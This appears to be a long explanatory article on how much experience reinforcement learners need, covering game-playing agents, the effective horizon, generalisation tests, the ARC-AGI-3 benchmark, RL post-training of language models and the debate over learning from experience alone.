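- It searched ahead. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, and its network learned to imitate the moves that the search preferred.
- Its network suited the board. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every point, so a pattern learned in one corner also counts in the others. Training used rotated and reflected positions too, which gives eight versions of each.
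- Its opponent was always about as strong as itself, so wins and losses both occurred from the first day. It never had to search for a first reward, as a learner does on DeepSea.

Silver and colleagues left the rotations and reflections out of AlphaZero because chess and shogi don't have those symmetries. The program still learned to beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, in 44 million training games.

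The more favourable theorems don't explain these numbers either. They assume a class of functions with a small eluder dimension, or something comparable, and no one has shown that a network like AlphaGo Zero's meets that condition. So the Go results show that an enormous S need not be an obstacle, but they give little idea of how many games a different problem would take.

### Atari games: from 38 days of play to two hours

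Agents that learn Atari games usually start with less. They receive the screen and the score, and have to discover the rules by pressing buttons. *Learning to Play* dates the breakthrough to 2013, when Mnih and colleagues trained the first deep Q-network (DQN) directly on the pixels. The better-known 2015 version used 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. In 2020 Agent57, which used a meta-controller to adjust its exploration, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames on the hardest of them, or more than 40 years of play.

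Other researchers tried to train agents with as little experience as possible. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes the Atari 100k test, which allows an agent 400,000 frames in each of 26 games. The agent chooses an action every four frames, so it makes 100,000 choices in 1.85 hours of play per game. That is a five-hundredth of DQN's experience, and as many steps as the warehouse robot takes in 1,000 episodes.

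Researchers usually report results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In 2021 the agent EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. By mid-2025 its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record. It learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead at every step, much as AlphaZero searches using the real rules. Another strong agent, BBF, has no such model and relies partly on resetting its network periodically during training.

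Scores differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with an ensemble of networks. On Alien, the combination averaged 1,205 points, or 15% on the human scale, where random play (185 points) is 0% and a person's score (7,128 points) is 100%. On Amidar it reached 16%. BBF alone reached 13% on Alien and 12% on Amidar.

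Developing such an agent also takes more than two hours of play. Researchers have worked on these 26 games for years, and they choose network sizes and learning rates by testing what works on them. The play in those tests doesn't count towards the 100,000 steps, and someone with a new problem may have to run similar tests.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that explains why agents learn some games quickly and others not at all. Neither the number of states nor the worst case explains this. They wrote a program to enumerate every state of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of games with program-generated levels) and 33 grid puzzles from MiniGrid. They shortened some games to keep the tables manageable. Episodes lasted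 10 to 200 steps, and the largest environments had tens of millions of states.

They then trained two standard agents, DQN and PPO (a popular policy gradient method), for 5 million steps in each environment. Both explore largely at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

In 104 of the 155 environments, a learner could act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward if it played at random from then on. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 environments (77%), but in 15 of the other 51 (29%).

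Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm on this finding, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP:

1. From the starting state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure from the next step.

Each of the H rounds takes Aᵏ × m episodes of H steps. The total number of steps is therefore

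H² × A^(k + log_A m)

and the exponent k + log_A m, for the best choice of k and m, is the effective horizon. In the worst case a learner has to try about half of all possible action sequences, which takes H × A^H/2 steps. The effective horizon takes the place of H in the exponent.

Suppose the warehouse robot always started in the same state, nothing happened by chance, and 64 random continuations were enough to show which of its four moves was best. Then k would be 1 and the effective horizon would be 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. GORP would need 100² × 4⁴ = 2.56 million steps, or about a month at one step per second, compared with 8 × 10⁶¹ steps in the worst case. But if the only reward were at a shelf 60 squares away, random play would almost never find it, and the effective horizon would be close to 30.

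The estimate of 2.56 million steps doesn't contain S. But GORP finds only one good sequence of actions from one starting state. The real robot can start in any of 102.4 million states, so it needs a policy for all of them.

Learning can be easy even when the reward comes late. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a world that gives a reward of 1 immediately after each correct action with a world that gives the same total at the end of the episode. The effective horizon is equally short in both, because a correct first action raises the average final reward even if the remaining actions are random. The horizon is long when only one exact sequence of actions is rewarded.

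The table compares several bounds with the number of steps PPO needed. The correlation is between rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the environments by the bound puts them in the right order of difficulty. The last column shows how often a bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within 5 million steps.

| Bound | Correlation | Typical factor by which it was wrong | Success predicted correctly |
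|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H × A^H/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning a few steps ahead, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration, S × A × H | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual number of steps | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

PPO succeeded in 61% of the environments, so always predicting success would be almost as accurate as using the worst-case bound. Ranking the environments by effective horizon worked about as well as ranking them by DQN's results.

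The row for S × A × H is the most relevant to the method of counting states. That bound was typically wrong by a factor of only 20, but it was a poor predictor of which environments were harder. Part of its apparent accuracy comes from including only environments that PPO solved within 5 million steps.

### Explaining a solved problem and predicting a new one

These results support a serious criticism of worst-case theory, which is that its proofs use worlds where one good action is hidden among billions of identical ones, and people rarely build games or machines like that. Game designers want players to notice progress, and engineers who choose rewards usually want the learner to notice it too. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a busy road, and random moves after a good start still help. Both agents solved this task in less than 1.5 million steps. The worst-case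 estimate is about 10²⁵ steps, while the estimate based on the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, is about 180 million steps.

However, Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the effective horizon only because they knew every state, transition and reward. Anyone who knows these can calculate the optimal policy directly, and no longer needs to know how long learning would take. S, A and H are much easier to estimate in advance. The 86% in the table is based on the cut-off that worked best on the same environments, so predictions for new ones would probably be less accurate.

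Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, is a tougher test. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 such variants of the MiniGrid puzzles. The speedups predicted using the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual speedups for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the bound that ignores later rewards did better, at 0.70. Bounds that contain only S, A and H can't predict any change, because they don't depend on the reward.

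The idea is still useful before training. The robot's owner could test each of the four moves from a typical starting state by running 64 episodes that begin with that move and continue with random play, for 256 episodes in total, and then compare the average rewards. If the averages clearly differ, a standard agent has something to learn from. If no reward appears at all, the owner should change the exploration method, the reward or the starting states before starting a long training run.

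### Generalising or memorising

GORP doesn't use the screen as input and produces a fixed list of button presses, but it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155 environments. A high score in a deterministic game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything general. Atari games, as researchers commonly use them, have only 30 possible starting states.

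The usual check is to test agents on levels held back from training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed Procgen, a set of 16 games with practically unlimited levels, for this purpose (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The difference between the training and test scores is the generalisation gap.

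With a few hundred training levels, the gap was large in almost every game. It shrank with more levels, but in some games closing it took as many as 10,000. In many games the training score also began to rise once the set was large enough. An agent that memorised each level separately should find a larger set harder, so the rise suggests that the agents had begun to learn rules that apply across levels.

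Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents progressed steadily through the sequence but did very badly on new levels. A training curve can look the same whether or not an agent is learning something that works on new levels.

The warehouse owner can run a similar test by training the robot on 900 of the 1,024 combinations of full and empty shelves, then testing it on the other 124. If it does equally well on both sets, it isn't learning each combination separately, and 1,024 is the wrong factor to put into S.

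Held-out levels are a poor test of generalisation if the training set covers the possibilities too densely. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened to its two earlier puzzle tests. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The hidden puzzles then differ little from those used in training. The foundation reports that Gemini 3 used the correct numbering of the puzzle colours in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention the numbering.

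### What people know before they start

People usually learn a new video game in minutes. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tried to measure how much of this is due to prior knowledge. The study began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures and took 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learner with a "curiosity" bonus for surprising outcomes needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

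The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. Dubey and colleagues made several versions by changing the game's appearance or controls, and gave each version to 120 new players without telling them the goal.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
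| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects made useless | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

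The knowledge that saved players the most time was very general. Knowing that a key opens a door helped less than knowing that anything that stands out is worth a visit, or that things that look alike behave alike. This last piece of knowledge is generalisation in the sense used here, and without it players had to keep exploring until the end of the game.

False assumptions did more harm than missing ones, as with the badly grouped states earlier. Players took 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading and 4.3 minutes when the pictures were uninformative.

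Twenty minutes is probably too low for an average person. Many players gave up, so Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. These players still knew that things fall down and that the left key moves the character left.

The experiment doesn't show that prior knowledge explains the whole difference between people and machines. In the small game, removing the cues reduced the learner's disadvantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The larger game was too hard for the learners of 2018, so people and machines can't be compared on the version without any cues.

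### New games, counted in actions

The ARC-AGI-3 test of March 2026 compares AI systems with people on 135 games that neither has seen before. Most of the games are secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

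The games are designed so that random actions won't win any level after the first, and the developers checked this by running up to a million random steps on each game. A person may need fewer than 5 actions for an easy first level and about 50 for a later one.

The score counts only actions in the game, however long the player thinks. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

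with a limit on the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. A system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. In the official test a run ends when the system has used five times the human number, so a system that only just finished every level would score about 4%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a six-game preview in 2025 was a reinforcement learner with a convolutional network, which scored 12.58%. On the full test in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5%, so these models finished almost none of the levels.

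This changed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it can keep only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

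In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public had one attempt at each game they played. On the 25 public games, they completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human baseline for a level includes only the people who completed it, so the latest models are more efficient than the typical successful player, and more reliable than the typical player overall.

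The low scores in March also had causes other than slow learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on the official test, but it completed every level of five public games that *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote as text with nearly the same logic. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal. Memory also mattered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's improvement to keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

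Other failures resemble those of Dubey's players and the Procgen agents. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these models sometimes mistook a game for a familiar one and sometimes completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next one.

All the recent high scores come from pretrained models, so they show how few actions a learner needs when it already has the right knowledge. They don't show that a learner can start from nothing and master a game in 50 actions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, rather than training its network on the test games. Each rule it confirms or rejects can apply to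 many states at once.

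## Starting from a pretrained model instead of from nothing

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens at each step, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than there are positions in Go. Even so, developers routinely use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

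*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text fully determines the next state, so the learner knows all the transitions in advance. It only has to discover the reward, which is usually 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

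Learning to write texts that solve a problem would be hopeless for a learner starting from nothing, because the possible texts form a tree with 100,000 branches at every node and rewards only at the leaves. But developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing texts. The resulting base model gives most of its probability to texts that make sense, and often some to texts that solve the problem.

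### How often a right answer turns up

The number of samples needed to find a right answer depends on coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to the behaviour it has to learn, and not on the number of possible texts, which is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, then 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing a right answer, and 3,000 samples have a 95% chance.

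Length still matters, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If the model gives each token of a particular 1,000-token solution a probability of 99%, it writes that solution about once in 23,000 tries. At 90% per token, it does so about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries. But many different texts reach the same right answer, and their probabilities add up.

The warehouse robot could benefit in the same way. With random moves, it would reach a shelf 60 squares away about once in 5 × 10¹⁷ episodes. Suppose its owner instead starts from a driving policy trained in other warehouses, which picks the right direction 90% of the time. Even if the first 60 moves all had to be right, the robot would reach the shelf about once in 560 episodes.

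A common algorithm for language models, GRPO, shows what happens when right answers are too rare. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the reward.

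With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about one group in 125 contains a right answer. With a rate of 1 in 10⁹, only about one group in 125 million does, so at the lower rate the model learns almost nothing from a reward given only for right answers.

### What a cleverer learner can save

A learner might avoid some of this work by choosing more carefully which answers to try. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) calculate how much work this can save. They count the answers the model writes separately from the answers the learner has checked for a reward, since checking can take more time or money than writing, for example if it requires a person or a slow program.

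Their learner can reach the model only through a sampling oracle, which means that it submits a prompt and gets back an answer with d features. It can't look through all possible answers for the best one. Its aim is to maximise

reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model.

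Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the base model gives it once in 1,000 tries. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives it 96% of the time, so C is about 960. If the base model gives it once in 10⁹ tries, the best policy almost never gives it, because the penalty for moving that far from the base model would exceed the reward. With β = 0.04, the penalty is smaller than the reward, and C is nearly a billion.

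Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers or have the model write at least about

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

answers, for rewards of at most 1. The second and third terms can make this much smaller than C. With β = 0.04 and at least 16,000 features, the bound is about 270,000. In the proof, one right answer is hidden among many, and the learner sees an answer's features only after the model has written it. The learner can guess which direction in feature space leads to the answer, which takes exponentially many guesses, or keep sampling until the answer appears.

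The number of rewards, however, need not depend on C. Foster and colleagues show this with an algorithm called SpannerSampling:

1. The base model writes many pairs of answers. The learner asks for rewards only when the difference between the two answers' features is unlike what it has already seen. Its test uses the same formula as the exploration bonus in LSVI-UCB.
2. The learner fits weights that predict differences in reward from differences in features.
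3. The base model writes more answers, and the learner accepts each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. It ignores predictions for features that the pairs from step 1 don't cover.
4. The learner has an accepted answer and an ordinary one checked, adds the results to its data and returns to step 2.

With 50 features, β = 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formulas for SpannerSampling give about 250,000 rewards, whatever C is. But the model has to write about 6 × 10¹² × C answers to find the rare good ones, leaving out constants and logarithms. The finished policy also needs about C samples for every answer it gives, because it still filters what the base model writes.

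Exploring from partial texts can also reduce the amount of text the model must generate. Suppose the best policy never makes a token more than twice as likely as the base model does. Over 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole text can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Foster and colleagues have a second algorithm for which the amount of generated text depends on the ratio per token, here 2, and grows polynomially. The algorithm must be able to restart from any partial text, which is easy with a language model. It also needs features that can express the best policy's choice at every token, which is a harder condition to meet.

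### Why predicting text produces coverage

The loss that developers usually use to judge pretraining can be misleading. It measures how improbable real text is under the model, on average. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, the coverage profile. For a budget of N attempts, this is the share of texts in the data to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better.

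Suppose model A makes every text e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than it is in the data. Model B matches the data on 90% of texts but makes the other 10% e²⁰⁰ times less likely. The average excess loss per text is 10 for A and 0.1 × 200 = 20 for B, so B is worse by this measure. But with a budget of 1,000 attempts, A misses every text and B misses only 10%.

Training on next-token prediction keeps this share low because it favours the candidate that gives the training texts the highest total log-probability. Suppose a candidate makes 5% of a million training texts at least 1,000 times too unlikely. Each of these 50,000 texts lowers its total by at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, relative to the true distribution, which adds up to at least 345,000. The candidate would have to make up this difference on the other texts, where chance allows only a limited gain.

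Chen and colleagues show that this limit depends on how rich the class of candidates is, and need not grow with the length of the texts. The excess loss, by contrast, can grow in proportion to length. Their result also assumes realisability, meaning that the true distribution is one of the candidates.

Very rare texts show the difference most clearly. If one kind of text makes up 1 in 10,000 texts and the model trains on only 1,000, the training set will probably contain none of that kind. The model may then give it a probability of zero, which makes the excess loss infinite even though the model has missed only 1 text in 10,000.

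In an experiment with a graph puzzle, the excess loss grew with the length of the solutions while the coverage profile stayed about the same. The profile also predicted success within N attempts better than the loss did when N was large. Sometimes the loss kept improving while coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't the best starting point.

If the pretraining data rarely contain right answers to a kind of problem, even a perfect model of the data will rarely produce them. Developers usually can't calculate the coverage profile, because the true probabilities of texts are unknown, but they can have the base model try a few hundred problems many times and count the successes.

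### Changing the starting probability

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage directly by changing how often models produced a particular film quotation before reinforcement began. They trained one copy of each model on film quotations, 20% of which were the target, trained a second copy to avoid the target, and left a third unchanged. They then rewarded each copy only for producing the exact quotation. The percentages come from 10,000 samples each.

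| Model | Unchanged copy: before | After | Copy trained on the quotation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every copy trained to avoid the quotation started at 0% and stayed there. So did the unchanged Qwen3-8B, the largest model, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily have better coverage of a given behaviour. The low results for the two smallest unchanged models are less conclusive, since longer training or larger groups might have helped.

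A second test used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers (x, y), each between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this right in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training it with a reward for the final answer alone raised the success rate to 10.2%, while training it with partial credit from another language model for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

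Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but their results support a weaker claim. The model already solved the problem about once in 25 tries. The copy trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it learned some of the intermediate steps. Writing the detailed reward also required knowing the solution, which a developer with an unsolved problem doesn't have.

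*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) examined how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. The researchers pretrained a small model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical texts, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. With the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs at this early stage did not improve at all.

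Once the model had been pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, reinforcement alone matched the standard method, in which the model first learns from written solutions, though it worked less well on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly on mathematics and reasoning, increased the gain from reinforcement far more than making the model four times larger did. Across the saved copies, the base model's success rate over several attempts predicted its score after reinforcement well, and measuring this rate before a long run takes little compute.

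### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once.

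Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 training steps are typical:

| Problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
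| MATH500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

Both changes can happen at once on a test with two problems that the base model solves 10% and 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model now usually solves the first problem, but pass@256 falls to 51% because it rarely solves the second even in 256 attempts.

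On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

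Training with random rewards provides further evidence that scores can rise without new abilities. Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that Qwen models can improve at mathematics when trained on a narrow set of problems with random rewards. These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training can only strengthen what the model already tends to do. Similar training cut an OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.

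The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They limited how far it could move from a reference model, which they updated periodically. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the base model was weakest.

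Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how strengthening old abilities can create new ones. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

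Whether this counts as a new ability depends on k. Wang and colleagues treat 0.24% as no ability, because 128 attempts will usually all fail. With 1,000 attempts, the base model would succeed at least once 91% of the time. For 20 steps, its success rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and no realistic number of attempts would find a solution. If training on short problems raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would solve 36% of the 20-step problems. For practical purposes that would be a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

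It also means a developer can improve coverage during training by starting with easier problems, much as the warehouse robot can start near the shelf and learn from there outwards.

This only works if the reward favours the right steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) compares the model's chance of getting the right final answer when it takes a certain step with its chance when it doesn't. Reinforcement makes the step more likely if the ratio of the first chance to the second is above 1. Suppose a careful method leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, because the model gets the later steps wrong, and a crude shortcut leads to it 20% of the time. The ratio for the careful method is then 0.25, so reinforcement teaches the model to avoid it.

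If the right steps have a clear enough advantage throughout, the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. This resembles a short effective horizon, where a good first move already improves the outcome even if the moves after it are random. But the proof by Barzilai and colleagues assumes that the learner keeps sampling until it finds a right answer, and doesn't count the time this takes. With poor coverage, this sampling could take up most of the total time.

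Bansal and colleagues suggest that the order of training explains part of the disagreement. Reinforcement applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from written solutions, reinforcement raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the written solutions had already shown the model most of what it could find. However, 32 attempts is a low limit. A problem the base model solves once in 200 tries would usually look unsolved before reinforcement and solved afterwards, even though the base model could already solve it.

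In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions from a stronger model, and then used GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' view quite well, since the stronger model supplied solutions that the weaker one rarely or never found.

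These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how far much larger models can go with much longer training. The success rate at the start is more useful for estimating how much experience a problem needs than whether the ability is labelled "new". If that rate is too low for the budget, the developer can add relevant pretraining data, worked solutions, easier problems or partial credit.

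### How much a reward can teach

Even a model that sometimes succeeds may learn slowly, because a reward contains little information. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward it gets at most one bit per episode, however long the episode lasts. Ord estimates that this reduces the information available to the model per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million.

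An attempt gives a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives an average of 0.011 bits, because failure is so predictable. At 1 in 10⁹, it gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits. Longer tasks slow learning further because each attempt takes more time and success is often rarer.

The same kind of count gives the minimum number of episodes needed to learn every state separately. In the earlier world where a four-sided die decides the right action in each state, there are two bits to learn per state. The warehouse robot's 102.4 million states would then require about 205 million bits, and with one right-or-wrong reward per episode, the robot would need at least that many episodes. A pretrained model may need far fewer bits. If it already has the skills and only has to choose the best of a million ways to combine them, 20 bits are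 enough in principle.

Counting bits doesn't measure how useful they are, though. Much of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task, whereas a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. An agent also sees more than its reward. A coding agent sees an error message when its program crashes, and a robot that hits a wall learns where the wall is. Ord's limit applies to learning from the reward alone. It is therefore a strong argument against using only a final score on long tasks, but a weaker one against learning from experience in general.

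### The case for learning from experience alone

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook that describes the can-collecting robot, think the field relies too much on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that these data are running out and contain only what people already know. They think future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. Silver is now pursuing this programme at his company Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton at Oak Lab, both started in 2026.

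Perhaps their best argument is that a base model gives reasonable probability only to the kinds of solution that people have written down. If a problem needs an idea unlike anything in the data, the model may give that idea a tiny probability, and more human text won't raise it. Yue and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A pretrained model makes the first rewards much easier to find, but it also keeps the search close to what the model already knows, since most texts that depart from that knowledge are nonsense.

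The programme has succeeded most clearly in games. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat an earlier version that had learned from them. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is a mixed case. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Their most direct answer to the argument from the number of states would be that an agent without human data can still generalise, so the lower bounds for tabula rasa learners don't apply to it. In Sutton's OaK design, short for "Options and Knowledge", the agent is also supposed to create its own features, set itself tasks based on them, and learn what its solutions to those tasks lead to, so that it can plan in larger steps.

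Another answer is that the bounds assume the wrong goal. Javed and Sutton (2024), in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the world is usually far larger than any agent. No agent can store the right action for every state, whatever its training, so it shouldn't aim to come within ε of the optimum everywhere. It should aim to do well in its current situation and keep adjusting as that changes. A robot that works in one aisle this week doesn't need good values for the other aisles yet. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou's result for agents with limited memory supports part of this answer, since the learning time depends on the number of agent states and not on the size of the world.

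Another possible reply to Ord is that an agent can learn to predict everything it senses. A robot that predicts 1,000 sensor readings at every step can get far more than one bit of information per episode, even when it earns no reward.

These are good answers to the claim that learning from nothing must take time proportional to S, but they don't show that it will be fast. The agent still needs assumptions that fit the world, and it needs more experience if it has to learn which features generalise. The big world hypothesis also lowers the standard of success, because an agent that only tracks its current situation may perform far below the optimum. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a simulator with exact rules, but a robot that takes one step per second gets only about 32 million steps in a year.

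A fair test would run the same learning algorithm from nothing and from a pretrained model, in a world without an exact simulator, and count all the experience each learner uses. The pretrained learner will almost certainly be ahead at first. If the learner that started from nothing overtakes it and keeps improving, as happened in Go, that would be strong evidence for Silver and Sutton's view. If the pretrained learner stays ahead at every practical amount of experience, in many different worlds, that would count against their view.

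The owner of the warehouse could run a smaller test by adding shelves that have no effect on the robot's task. If a robot that learns from nothing needs about the same amount of experience as before, it has learned what it can ignore. If its learning time doubles with each added shelf, it has the same problem as a robot that learns with a table.
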